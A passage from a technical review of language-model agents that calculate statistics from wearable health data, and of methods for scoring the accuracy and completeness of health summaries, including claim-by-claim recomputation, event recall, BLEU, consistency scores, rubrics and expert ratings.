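Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024) introduced the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA) in *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. PHIA is a language model that works in a loop of three steps. In the Thought step, the model writes a plan. In the Act step, it writes Python code or a web search, which another program runs. In the Observe step, the output goes back into the prompt, and the model either starts another round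 or writes its answer.

In one example, a user asks how to feel more energetic. The model looks up general advice, then writes code to calculate the user's average sleep (446 minutes) and the share of nights below seven hours (30%). Its answer includes the 30% figure as the code returned it.

Two experts wrote question templates with blanks for details such as the measure and the period. Filling in the blanks produced 4,000 questions, like "What was my step count yesterday?", each with code that calculates the reference answer. The records came from four synthetic people.

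| Method | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating from a table in the prompt | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 22% |
| Step-by-step reasoning about data in the prompt | GPT-4 | 53.6% |
| Writing code once | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 74% |
| PHIA's loop | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 84% |

When the same model wrote code instead of calculating in text, its accuracy rose from 22% to 74%, and the loop added another ten percentage points. The GPT-4 result is harder to interpret because both the model and the prompt differed.

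Gemini 1.0 Ultra could write out its sums, and one worked example in its prompt showed the full addition of 24 heart rates. But an answer of 2.53 counted as wrong if the true answer was 2.54, so some failures may have been near misses that wouldn't matter in a summary. The model is also several generations old, and current models do far better with raw numbers.

Writing code introduces its own errors. Among PHIA's answers that used code, 19.2% included code that failed to run properly, compared with 39.5% when the model wrote code only once. PHIA recovered from such a failure in 11.4% of cases. These failures produce an error message, but code that runs on the wrong column or dates returns a believable number with no warning.

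*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that plans the analysis in one stage and turns the plan into code in the next. Seven data scientists wrote 173 tests for the code, covering 25 difficult requests. On the first attempt, the underlying Gemini model passed 58.4% of the tests and the new system passed 75.5%, which rose to 79.0% after up to five rounds of correction. Errors in handling the data fell from 25.4% to 11.0%.

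Heydari and colleagues also graded the plans on whether they checked that there was enough data. The underlying model scored 5.3% and the new system scored 66.5%. The low score matters because, without this check, code can average four days of data and report the result as a weekly average. These were Gemini 2 models, however, and newer models may check more often.

### One set of questions, three ways to reach the data

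PHIA's model writes new code for every question, whereas the model in AskWearables, described earlier, can only choose from functions that people have written and tested. Kodathala and colleagues compared the AskWearables design with two others in November 2026, using nine models, including the frontier models claude-fable-5.2, gpt-6.2-astra and gemini-4-neon.

The researchers generated 45 days of data for each of ten synthetic people, with one record of what the person actually did and another of what the devices reported. They took the reference answers from the first record, so a device fault could not cause a wrong answer to be marked correct.

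Nine of the ten records contained a deliberate fault or a difficult pattern, and the tenth was clean. One person's phone duplicated steps from their watch, another was missing five days of data, and a third had not uploaded the last three days. Others had travelled across time zones, been through a clock change or switched to a new watch. One slept much less than usual on the last three nights, and two had a steady rise or fall in heart-rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats).

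Each model answered ten questions about each person in three conditions:

- With raw numbers, the prompt contained all 45 days, with one row per device per day.
- With open tools, the model could fetch daily values for any measure and dates, but still had to do the calculation.
- With computed answers, the model sent its question to AskWearables and received a short packet of results and warnings.

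The model had to finish with a number, a label such as "up" or "flat", or "unknown". Step counts could be off by up to 2% and average sleep by up to 3%, but the number of workouts had to be exact. If the true count was 7,409 steps, any answer from 7,261 to 7,557 was marked correct. For someone who slept seven hours a night, the margin was about 13 minutes. These margins allow for rounding but not for errors caused by an extra device or a missing day.

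### Accuracy by model and question

Across all nine models, accuracy was 83% with raw numbers, 82% with open tools and 97% with computed answers.

| Model | Raw numbers | Open tools | Computed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3.3-70b | 63% | 44% | 98% |
| llama-4-scout | 72% | 68% | 95% |
| mistral-small-3.1 | 72% | 65% | 94% |
| gemma-4-26b | 78% | 94% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 88% | 95% |
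| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| gemini-4-neon | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| gpt-6.2-astra | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| claude-fable-5.2 | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The open-tools results show that fetching the right rows isn't enough. Most models calculated no better from a short list they had requested than from the full record, and llama-3.3-70b did much worse with the short list.

When answers were computed, llama-3.3-70b wrote the queries for every model, so some smaller models had help from a larger one. That can't explain llama-3.3-70b's own rise from 63% to 98%, because it wrote its own queries. Besides moving the arithmetic into code, AskWearables chose between devices, warned about missing data and came with an instruction to rely on its numbers. Kodathala and colleagues did not test these features separately.

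| Question | Raw numbers | Open tools | Computed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps yesterday | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Total steps, 7 days | 80% | 68% | 96% |
| Steps this week against the week before | 87% | 83% | 92% |
| Average sleep, 7 nights | 88% | 90% | 99% |
| Any night under six hours, 7 nights | 96% | 80% | 92% |
| Less sleep than usual, 3 nights | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| Resting heart rate yesterday | 98% | 99% | 100% |
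| Average resting heart rate, 14 days | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Trend in heart-rate variability, 4 weeks | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Number of workouts, 14 days | 71% | 89% | 98% |

Models rarely misread a single day's value. They did nearly as well on the question about nights under six hours, which requires comparing each of seven numbers with six but no addition. Scores on that question fell four points with computed answers, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

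The trend question was by far the hardest, and models reading the raw numbers scored 44% on it. Only two of the ten people had a trend, so answering "flat" every time would have scored 80%. The scores for individual people imply that at least 37 of the 50 wrong answers were about people with no trend. In some of those runs the model gave no answer, but in nearly all the others it must have reported a trend that wasn't there. This is the study's most direct evidence that models reading a column of numbers mistake noise for change.

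### Extra steps and missing days

The two step-count errors described earlier have different causes, and the code prevented only one of them reliably.

In the record with duplicate steps, the phone counted 90% of the watch's steps during nine of the 15 hours when the person was awake. If the walking was spread evenly over the day, the phone would have recorded 54% of the watch's 7,409 steps, or about 4,000. gpt-oss-120b's answer of 11,405 was 3,996 too high, so it had evidently added the two devices' rows correctly when it should have used only one. It made the same mistake with open tools because they also returned a row for each device.

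AskWearables avoided the error by using one device per day, choosing a watch over a phone when both have enough data. With its packet, gpt-oss-120b answered 7,409. However, the test record suits this rule because the phone never counted a step that the watch missed. If a real person took a walk with the phone while the watch was charging, the rule could leave that walk out.

In the missing-days case, the packet included the partial total of 29,680 steps, with a note that it "covers only 4 of 7 days, so the true total is unknown", and a separate warning that three days had no data. Mistral-small-3.1 correctly answered "unknown", but llama-3.3-70b answered 29,680. That would have been the right answer to a question about recorded steps, but in a summary it would probably have appeared as the week's total.

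Five of the 100 questions had "unknown" as their only correct answer. Across the nine models, 31 of 45 answers to these questions were correct with raw numbers, and 41 of 45 with computed answers. The three frontier models and the two gpt-oss models were right every time in both conditions. The warnings therefore helped the weaker models most, though these models still sometimes answered incorrectly despite them.

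With computed answers, the models made 29 errors in 900 attempts. The most common error was ignoring a warning about missing data. The model had received a packet in 28 of the 29 cases, and in the other, AskWearables had refused every version of the question.

### How much of the gain survives

The 14-point advantage over raw numbers overstates the benefit of calculating in code. Each model could write at most 4,000 tokens per call, and in 37 attempts with raw numbers, the model reached that limit before answering. Leaving out the unfinished questions reduces the overall advantage to 11 points. Eighteen of the unfinished attempts were gemini-4-neon's. It answered all its other questions correctly, scoring 82%, so a higher limit might have removed its apparent weakness.

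The trend question also favoured AskWearables. Only about one flat four-week series in 50 has a slope that passes its cut-off by chance. The reference answer was "flat" for the eight of ten people without a planted trend, so a strict rule was almost certain to be right about them. The code would have scored lower if the reference had counted smaller changes as trends. Excluding this question as well reduces the advantage to seven points, with a 95% confidence interval of five to ten.

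Kodathala and colleagues built the system they tested and wrote the questions, all of which gave exact dates. With unfinished attempts excluded, the three frontier models had little room to improve, so the synthetic test provides almost no evidence that moving the arithmetic into code makes their answers more accurate.

Two further tests used other people's data. The first asked 152 questions about 16 real Fitbit users and covered only the six open-weight models. A separate program produced the reference answers. Computed answers raised llama-3.3-70b's accuracy from 63% to 84% but lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 91% to 80%. When "unknown" was the only correct answer, the models gave it in 12 of 48 attempts with raw numbers but in only three with computed answers, reversing the earlier result for missing data. After the researchers improved the instructions for writing queries, overall accuracy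 with computed answers rose from 83% to 88%, and the two gpt-oss models were no longer significantly worse than with raw numbers. Because the researchers had already seen the first results for these records, the improvement needs testing on new ones.

The second test used 120 of PHIA's questions that AskWearables should have been able to answer. Average accuracy was 56% with raw numbers and 50% with computed answers. Two of the frontier models had some of the largest drops, gpt-6.2-astra from 65% to 45% and claude-fable-5.2 from 67% to 52%, while gemini-4-neon rose from 43% to 50%.

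Of 1,080 attempts with computed answers, 593 disagreed with PHIA's reference answers, but poor arithmetic was not the main reason. In 191 of these, the question was on how many days the person had met some condition. AskWearables had calculated the number but passed on only "yes" or "no", because its designers wanted it to reveal as little as possible. In another 108, the system refused a query for heart rate because it had permission to release resting heart rate, which PHIA's reference used, but not heart rate itself. The model had the right value and gave a different answer in only 15 attempts.

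Nearly every error on the synthetic questions came after a packet had arrived, but on questions that the system's designers had not written, the more common problem was that the right result never reached the model.

Kodathala and colleagues then changed the system to pass on counts, made further changes, and tested it on new PHIA questions. The six open-weight models averaged 55% accuracy whether they received computed answers or raw numbers, but the effect varied widely by model. Llama-3.3-70b scored higher with computed answers than with raw numbers (60% against 45%), while gpt-oss-120b scored lower (52% against 70%).

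The study suggests that a weak model benefits from receiving calculated results, especially for totals, long averages and trends. A strong model may lose more from being restricted to a set of functions than it gains from their reliability. Kodathala and colleagues did not compare their system with a code-writing agent like PHIA, so their results don't show whether writing new code would have avoided that loss.

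### Asking the same question five times

To test repeatability, the researchers put 20 questions about sleep to each of the six open-weight models five times. With raw numbers, all five answers were identical for 49% of the questions, compared with 86% with computed answers. All five were correct for 70% and 88% respectively. (With raw numbers, more questions had five correct answers than five identical ones because slightly different averages can all fall within the 3% margin.)

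The code returns the same packet for the same query, data and hour. Any remaining variation comes from the model that writes the query or the one that reads the result. With computed answers instead of raw numbers, llama-3.3-70b gave five identical answers on 20 questions, up from seven. But gpt-oss-120b was right all five times on only 14 questions, down from 19.

These questions were also easy to repeat because the packet reduced each one to a single value or comparison. The test did not include trends, thresholds or any of the frontier models.

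Repeatability can make errors harder to catch when someone checks a summary by asking again. A different second answer warns them that the first may have been wrong, but a query that always covers the wrong week will produce the same wrong figure, which may then look more reliable.

### The wrong period or definition

Code that compares this week with last week uses whatever dates it receives, even if they are wrong. One revision of Kodathala and colleagues' instructions accidentally made the model that writes queries worse at choosing those dates. On 167 requests for such comparisons, the number of queries that were off by a week rose from two to 25. In the main test, correct answers to the weekly comparison fell from 83 out of 90 to 73, then rose to 88 when the instructions included the exact dates. The functions that did the arithmetic were the same throughout.

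Human programmers make similar mistakes. Kodathala and colleagues found that PHIA's reference answers for "the last seven days" cover eight. For someone who walks 7,420 steps a day, the extra day raises the total from 51,940 to 59,360.

They also ran their functions with hand-written queries on 1,837 of PHIA's questions. The results matched 94.7% of the reference answers when the queries used PHIA's time periods, but only 78.1% when the queries followed the wording of the questions. An extra day in the time period accounted for 305 disagreements. When the periods were the same, the functions matched every reference answer for averages, totals and other aggregates.

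Definitions cause another set of disagreements. PHIA's "sleep minutes" measure time in bed, while AskWearables' sleep duration measures time asleep. Someone who spends seven and a half hours in bed and sleeps for six hours and fifty minutes meets a seven-hour target by the first measure but misses it by the second. Even with the same dates, the two systems disagreed on 80 of 199 questions about thresholds, all of them concerning sleep. A summary needs to specify "time in bed" or "time asleep", because "sleep" could mean either.

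### Correct results, wrong sentences

Even when code calculates the right number, the model can describe it wrongly. Merrill and colleagues wrote examples for PHIA's prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like, and some of them contain this kind of error. In one, code correctly calculates an average of 6,992 steps a day, but the answer describes this as below "the recommended 10,000 steps per day". WHO's activity guideline has no step target.

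In another example, code finds a correlation of 0.24 between deep sleep and resting heart rate, and the answer given is that heart rate tends to rise slightly as deep sleep increases. With a month of data, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. The code should have included a significance test. Without one, the model had no figure to indicate that the link might be noise. PHIA's model may well have learned from these examples to write similar sentences about other people's data.

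More explicit results can help only if the model uses them. With AskWearables, models twice answered that someone had slept less than six hours on at least one night, even though the packet listed the answer as unknown and three of the seven nights were missing.

### What precomputed statistics leave out

Statistics are shorter than the readings they describe because they discard information. Suppose someone sorts the ten June heart rates from lowest to highest:

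57, 58, 58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 60, 61, 61

The average is still 59.3, and the extremes, median and interquartile range are also unchanged. But if these were the readings for 1 to 10 June in that order, the slope would be 0.43 beats a day and *t* would be about 12, instead of 1.5 for the real series. A model that receives only the average and the extremes cannot distinguish an established rise from a series with no clear trend. It needs either the dated readings or a separate calculation of the slope.

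This partly explains why general statistics helped GPT-5.4 so little in Lee and colleagues' test. Code can calculate almost anything from a daily record, but someone has to request the right calculation while the daily values are still available.

AskWearables has no functions for medians, measures of spread, percentages or time in heart-rate zones, so 2,163 of PHIA's 4,000 questions were outside its range. On a sample of 60 such questions, models replied "unknown" in 84% of attempts when given computed answers, compared with 48% when given raw numbers.

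Of the 60 questions, 26 could be answered from the full record, so refusing to answer means missing some correct answers. But when models tried to calculate those answers from raw numbers, only 54 of 234 attempts matched PHIA's references. A tested function for the median or standard deviation would have been better than either refusing or having the model do the calculation.

These choices matter even more for a summary than for an answer to a question, because the user may not name a measure or a calculation. If the packet for the earlier example week of blood pressure readings contains only the average, telling the model to mention unusual readings won't help, because its input contains no individual readings.

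## Tests of whole written summaries and of the scores they receive

Evaluating a whole summary requires checking its claims against the data and checking whether it leaves out anything important. Most of the scores researchers give to summaries measure only one of these, and some measure neither.

### Checking each claim

Claim-by-claim recomputation starts with the summary. The checker splits it into separate claims and identifies the measure, period and operation in each. For example, "Your systolic pressure averaged 133 this week" involves systolic pressure, seven days and a mean. Code then repeats the calculation from the data, and the checker labels the claim.

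Suppose a model wrote the following summary of the earlier blood pressure week, in which the readings from Monday to Sunday were 128, 131, 127, 133, 152, 129 and 131:

> Your systolic pressure averaged 133 this week, below the European home cut-off of 135. Your lowest reading was 127, on Wednesday. Your pressure has been rising slowly since Monday, but five of your seven readings were under 130. It tends to be higher in the evenings.

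| Claim | What code computes | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 133 | Mean of the seven readings | 133 | Correct |
| Below 135 | 133 set against the cut-off | Below | Correct |
| Lowest was 127, on Wednesday | Minimum and its date | 127, Wednesday | Correct |
| Creeping up since Monday | Slope divided by its standard error | *t* of about 0.6, no trend | Misstatement |
| Five readings under 130 | Count of readings under 130 | Three | Misstatement |
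| Higher in the evenings | Evening average minus morning average | No evening readings | Fabricated claim |

Three of the six claims are correct, so the summary's precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 50%.

Friday's reading of 152 is missing from the table because the summary contains no claim about it. Without its last two sentences, the summary would have had 100% precision while still omitting Friday's reading.

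The calculations are easy to automate, but finding the claims in a summary is harder. In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe series of numbers from 11 fields, including air quality, shop sales and COVID-19 cases. Another language model then extracted every mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation in each description, and code accepted those within 5% of the true value.

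Their results suggest that the extraction was not always reliable. They scored the same descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash four times, changing only the wording of the reference texts. The score for means does not use the reference texts, so it should have stayed the same. It ranged from 33% to 54%, probably because the extracting model picked out different claims each time. The score for maximums stayed at 98%.

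A tolerance of 5% is also too wide for blood pressure. For the example week, it would accept any average from about 126 to 140, including the false average of 138 used earlier, which is on the wrong side of the European home cut-off. A checker can use a narrower margin, check the verdict separately, or report the size of the errors, as MAPD does.

Another way to avoid the extraction problem is to have the model list its figures as it writes. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, did this for guidance based on 14 to 60 days of Fitbit records. Code compared the listed figures with the record. If they matched, another model read the guidance and identified the research findings it relied on, without knowing which ones the system had selected. The guidance passed only if the two sets of findings were identical, and the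 system had up to five attempts. A figure that the writing model used but did not list could still go unchecked.

### Turning readings into events

To find omissions, a checker first has to list what the summary should contain. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, which is also the source of the earlier example in which a summary gave a peak of 150 when the true peak was 188. They used records from 56 people with dementia who had medical devices and movement sensors in their homes. The records cover 2,803 patient-days (one person's data for one day), and the researchers kept 100 of these for testing.

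Fixed ranges turn these readings into events.

| Measure | Normal range |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | 50–90 beats per minute |
| Systolic pressure | 90–140 mmHg |
| Diastolic pressure | 60–90 mmHg |
| Temperature | 35.0–37.5 °C |

A value outside its range is an abnormality. If the values stay outside for at least 30 minutes, the day also has a duration event. Each day therefore has a set of events, *F*, and a set of measures with data, *M*. The study's two main scores are simple fractions:

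Event recall = events in *F* that the summary mentions ÷ all events in *F*

Coverage = measures in *M* that the summary mentions ÷ all measures in *M*

Suppose sensors recorded a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, activity and sleep. Systolic pressure was above 140 for 40 minutes and temperature fell to 34.8 °C, which count as two abnormalities and one duration event. The summary reads, "Blood pressure was high this morning. Heart rate was normal, and the patient slept for seven hours." It mentions one of the two abnormalities (50%), omits the duration event (0%) and covers three of the five measures (60%).

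An event counts as mentioned if the text includes the vital sign's name and a phrase such as "high" or "outside normal range", even if the numbers and times are wrong. The summary that reported a peak of 188 as 150 and placed it in the wrong half-hour would get full credit for reporting high blood pressure. A reading of 141 also counts as much as one of 188.

Event recall cannot detect fabricated claims either. With a limit of 140, the example blood pressure week has one event, Friday's 152, and the flawed summary scores 0%. Adding "Friday's reading was high" would raise its score to 100%, even though the false trend, wrong count and invented evening pattern would remain.

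### Results from the dementia-monitoring study

Shukla and colleagues gave models the data as raw numbers, as plots, or as precomputed statistics with flags for abnormal values. They also calculated three conventional scores. Two of them, SummaC and AlignScore, use trained models to estimate how well a text agrees with its source, and higher scores indicate better agreement. For the third, clarity, GPT-4o-mini rated each summary's coherence, readability and professional tone from 1 to 5.

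| Input | Model | Abnormalities | Duration events | Coverage | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 46.4% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Raw numbers | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 41.4% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
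| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

When given raw numbers, the models reported almost none of the abnormalities. Llama-3-8B reported a third of them when given the statistics, but it received 4.00 for clarity in both cases. A hospital choosing a system by its clarity score would have had no reason to prefer the version with statistics.

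Even with statistics and flags in the prompt, the best text model left out nearly two-thirds of the abnormalities. The models probably failed to select the flagged values or described them in words that the scoring didn't count. Faulty arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because code had already done the calculations. Llama-3.2-3B mentioned almost every measure but reported fewer than a fifth of the abnormalities, so high coverage of measures is poor evidence that a summary includes the important findings.

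The plot result is harder to interpret because both the model and its input changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model than the Llama and Gemma models, which have between 3 and 27 billion parameters and are well behind current systems. Gemini also received a separate plot for each vital sign, with the normal limits marked, which made full coverage easy.

The prompts differed too. The raw-number prompt asked for trends and significant spikes or dips but gave no normal ranges. The statistics prompt gave the ranges and asked for the words "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low". The plot prompt supplied complete sentences to fill in, with the exact name of the vital sign. Scoring is based on the presence of those words. A raw-number summary that reported a systolic peak of 177 without calling it high would have scored zero, so some of the zeros may reflect wording rather than omission.

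The test also seems to have contained few events. Every duration score is a multiple of 20%, as five events would produce. Four of the abnormality scores match 1, 9, 13 and 16 events out of 48, though the two highest don't fit that total exactly. If there were about 48 events, plots beat the best text model by roughly four, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between raw numbers and statistics is much larger and appears in all four models.

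Gemma-3-27B has exactly the same coverage with raw numbers as with statistics, although its recall differs greatly between the two. The identical coverage could be a coincidence or a copying error.

A more serious gap is that the researchers did not report the number of fabricated claims, which they defined as claims that match no event. A model that called every vital sign abnormal every day could score 100% for recall. Without a count of false alarms, readers can't tell whether a system with a recall of 45.7% raises them rarely or too often.

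Other evidence on plots is mixed. Models did worse with charts than with numbers in studies by Lee and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, most models given the numbers described a series about equally well with or without a plot. Printing the values on the plot helped far more than the shape of the line did. But in *TS-Reasoner* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote training descriptions from either numbers or plots, and the model trained on the plot-based descriptions did better on most tasks. A fair test of the dementia result would give Gemini 2.5 Pro the same days in all three forms, with the same ranges and instructions on wording.

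### Deciding which facts a summary should include

Four normal ranges produce a short list of events, but a richer set of rules produces far more than a summary can hold. TimeCap, the rule-based captioning system described earlier, generated an average of 48.5 captions for each person-week of Apple health data. Nearly half described spikes and trends, and more than a quarter combined several measures, such as heart rate and distance during a walk. A summary that reported only the five most important of 48 facts would have a recall of about 10%, even though it might be what a doctor wanted.

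Measuring event recall therefore requires a shortlist of events that the summary should mention, and choosing them is a clinical decision. For a blood pressure summary, the list might include readings far above the personal baseline, averages above the cut-off and gaps in the record, but not the second-highest reading of the week.

Rosenblattl and colleagues used TimeCap to create training data and did not score other models' summaries with it, but its captions could serve as the starting list. They point out that captions generated by fixed rules have two advantages over captions written by a language model. Anyone with the data can reproduce them, and they do not favour models that write like a particular language model.

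The rules can still be wrong about the person. Rosenblattl and colleagues warn that TimeCap can describe a missing or zero-filled period as an event. If the wearer took the watch off for an afternoon, the list might include a sudden drop in activity. A summary would then lose marks for correctly ignoring the drop and gain them for reporting it. The list needs the same checks for missing data as any other calculation.

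### Why precision and recall belong together

A model can raise its precision score by making very few claims. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, measured this effect on 2,000 series from fields such as weather, energy and economics. Their code computes up to 169 statistics for each series, then searches a model's description for statements of them.

Each claim receives a score between 0 and 1, equal to exp(−*e*²/2σ²), where *e* is the size of the error and σ is a margin set for that statistic. An exact value scores 1, a value off by σ scores 0.61, and one off by 2σ scores 0.14. As with Li and colleagues' scores, the average is not a percentage of correct answers.

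| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CGTime, the researchers' own model | 0.399 | 0.186 |
| Time-MQA-Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.024 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.306 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.270 | 0.097 |

Time-MQA-Qwen-2.5-7B had the second-highest precision, but the researchers averaged precision over only the 525 of its 2,000 descriptions in which the code found numerical claims. The problem showed up in recall, which covers all 2,000.

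The low scores do not show how well models summarize health data. Many of the statistics were too obscure for most people to want in a paragraph, and the researchers had trained their own model on the same kind of task. The method also uses rules to recognize claims, so it would count a correct average as missing if a model worded it in a way the rules did not cover.

### Scores that compare wording

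The oldest automatic scores compare a summary with a reference text. BLEU counts the short word sequences the two share, and ROUGE-L measures their longest common sequence. Both treat a number like any other word. Suppose the reference is "Systolic pressure averaged 133 this week, with a high of 152 on Friday." A summary that changed 152 to 125 would still match 12 of the 13 words, whereas a correct summary in different words might match only a few.

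Zhou and colleagues tested a small QwenVL model that wrote descriptions directly and a larger one that wrote a program to produce them. The small model got 50% of its stated means right and the larger one 98.5%, but both scored 0.060 on BLEU against human-edited references.

BLEU can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. GPT-5.1 scored 0.058, while Idefics 2, a small model that the researchers had trained on similar descriptions, scored 0.131. Yet GPT-5.1 was right more often about means (93% against 86%) and maximums (100% against 97%). Gemini 2.0 Flash's BLEU score also fell from 0.13 to as low as 0.06 when other models reworded the reference texts without changing any facts.

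To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues added a score that measures whether the numbers in the human-edited reference appear in the model's text. Finding the numbers has a weight of 0.7 and matching them closely has a weight of 0.3, because the researchers considered omissions worse than small rounding errors. GPT-5.1 scored highest. Unlike BLEU, the score can show that a summary left out 152, if the reference included it. However, it doesn't account for dates, so attaching the 152 to Thursday would not lower the score.

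Consistency scores such as SummaC and AlignScore compare the summary with its source instead of a reference text. They measure how well the source supports the summary's statements, so in principle they can detect misstatements and fabricated claims. Omissions usually don't lower the score, because a short, true sentence is fully consistent with a long record.

The dementia study shows that these scores can be misleading measures of completeness. The highest AlignScore, 0.44, went to a model that reported 2.1% of the abnormalities, and the lowest, 0.16, went to the model that reported the most. Researchers developed these scores for ordinary prose, but checking whether "blood pressure was high" follows from a table of readings requires a cut-off and some arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score is therefore weak evidence that its summaries contained false claims.

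### Model graders and yes/no questions

A more flexible method is to ask a language model to grade the summary. The grade depends heavily on what the model is asked to judge. In the dementia study, GPT-4o-mini's clarity ratings concerned style alone, so a summary that left out every abnormality could deserve a high rating. Broader questions rely more on the grader's own judgement, as the wide disagreement among Tian and colleagues' five graders suggests.

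Breaking the judgement into yes/no questions leaves less room for such differences. For the blood pressure week, the questions might be "Does the summary report Friday's reading as unusually high?" and "Does it avoid claiming a trend?" Each question has one right answer, which code can supply.

In *RubricsTree*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed more than 100 such questions, or rubrics, for replies from health assistants. A physician-led panel reviewed 4,000 real user queries to decide what the rubrics should cover. For each new query, a language model selects the relevant rubrics, and the reply's score is the weighted share of those rubrics that it passes.

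A rubric's weight depends partly on how many others share its branch, because each branch divides its weight equally among the branches or rubrics directly below it. If there are four main branches and one has five rubrics, each of those five counts for 1/20 of the total, while a rubric alone on its main branch counts for 1/4. A summary that omitted a dangerous reading could fail only one of those five rubrics and still score 95%, so the results on individual rubrics matter more than the total.

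Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the judgements of six experts who had not designed the rubrics. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Type of query | Yes/no rubrics | Grading by broad principles |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Action plan | 0.806 | 0.364 |
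| Symptoms | 0.724 | 0.540 |
| Explanation | 0.657 | 0.304 |
| All | 0.787 | 0.431 |

Scores from the rubrics matched the experts' scores much more closely on every type of query, and perfectly on health data. But this doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because an expert and a model could both accept an incorrect average of 138 if neither recalculated it.

Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know what the grader should find. For example, they could make three altered copies of a correct summary of the week's blood pressure readings, one with a wrong average of 138, one without Friday's reading and one with an invented claim about evenings. A good grader would mark down all three. A grader that marked down only the first would be catching wrong figures but missing omissions and inventions.

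Zhang and colleagues instead planted errors in the material surrounding the replies. They removed or corrupted either the assistant's instructions or the user's data, and counted a detection whenever the score fell below the score for the intact version. The rubrics detected more than 93% of cases with inappropriate instructions or inaccurate user data. Because even a tiny fall counted, a grader giving random scores could appear to detect up to half the errors. The rubrics did far better than that, but a lower score does not prove that the grader found the planted error.

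Models may not notice altered figures. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, models had to pick the true description of a series from several, some with changed statistics. Most did worse at this than at comparing two series. The test exaggerates the weakness, because the researchers kept only questions that another model had got wrong. A grader that can run code on the readings would be safer than one that can't.

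### Expert ratings

Experts can judge things that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a summary emphasizes the right finding. The largest such evaluation was of PH-LLM, a version of Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 further trained on sleep and fitness. In *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues (2024) worked with sleep specialists and athletic trainers to produce 857 case studies, 507 on sleep and 350 on fitness. Each combined about a month of wearable data with a written analysis. The input included averages and other precomputed statistics as well as daily values.

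The researchers used 757 of the cases for development and kept 100 for the final grading. For each of these 100, an expert graded one analysis by PH-LLM, one by Gemini Ultra 1.0 without the extra training, and one by another expert. The grader answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, on matters such as the use of the person's data, invented details, knowledge of the field and possible harm.

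On sleep, the experts' analyses received an average grade of 4.75, PH-LLM's 4.61 and Gemini Ultra 1.0's 4.51. On fitness, neither model's grades differed significantly from the experts'. Cosentino and colleagues acknowledge that most grades were so high that the three were difficult to tell apart.

An average over 15 questions can also hide a serious error. An analysis with a wrong sleep average might get 2 for its use of the data and 5 on the other 14 questions. Its overall grade would be 4.8, higher than the experts' own average. The researchers found that PH-LLM still occasionally misquoted people's data, but the overall grades don't show how often.

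The same expert graded all three analyses of a case and might have recognized the human one by its style. The human analyses also contained invented details, at a rate not significantly different from that of the models, so an expert's text is an imperfect reference for automatic scores.

Much of each analysis also consisted of possible causes and advice, which have no reference answer. The experts found recommendations the hardest part to write and to judge, because the data did not include people's jobs or family circumstances. A high grade for advice does not show whether the averages were right.

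To save the experts time, Cosentino and colleagues trained a smaller Gemini model to predict the experts' grades. It learned from about 38 cases in each field and predicted the grades for 12 others. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, and it ranked the three sources in a similar order. But it learned to reproduce the experts' grades, including any given by experts who had overlooked an error. The researchers sensibly used it to choose promising versions of PH-LLM during development and left the final grading to people.

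Tan and colleagues got similarly high ratings for a much smaller model. Medical students gave its sleep guidance 4.99 out of 5 for safety, 4.74 for readability and 4.06 for overall quality. The research team supplied the raters, and a safety score so close to the maximum leaves almost no room to detect differences between models.

### Marking individual errors

Asking people to mark each error is more informative than asking them for an overall grade. Thomson and Reiter proposed such a method in 2020 for computer-written basketball reports. Annotators underline each mistake and classify it, for example as a wrong number, name or word. For a health summary, they would also need the readings and the reference answers, because they can't tell from the text alone whether an average is correct.

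Zhou and colleagues had people check 2,879 claims in descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had received precomputed statistics along with the numbers. Of these claims, 98.6% were correct, and the results were similar for means, extremes and trends. The researchers found the claims by searching for words such as "average" and "peak", so they may have missed claims with less common wording.

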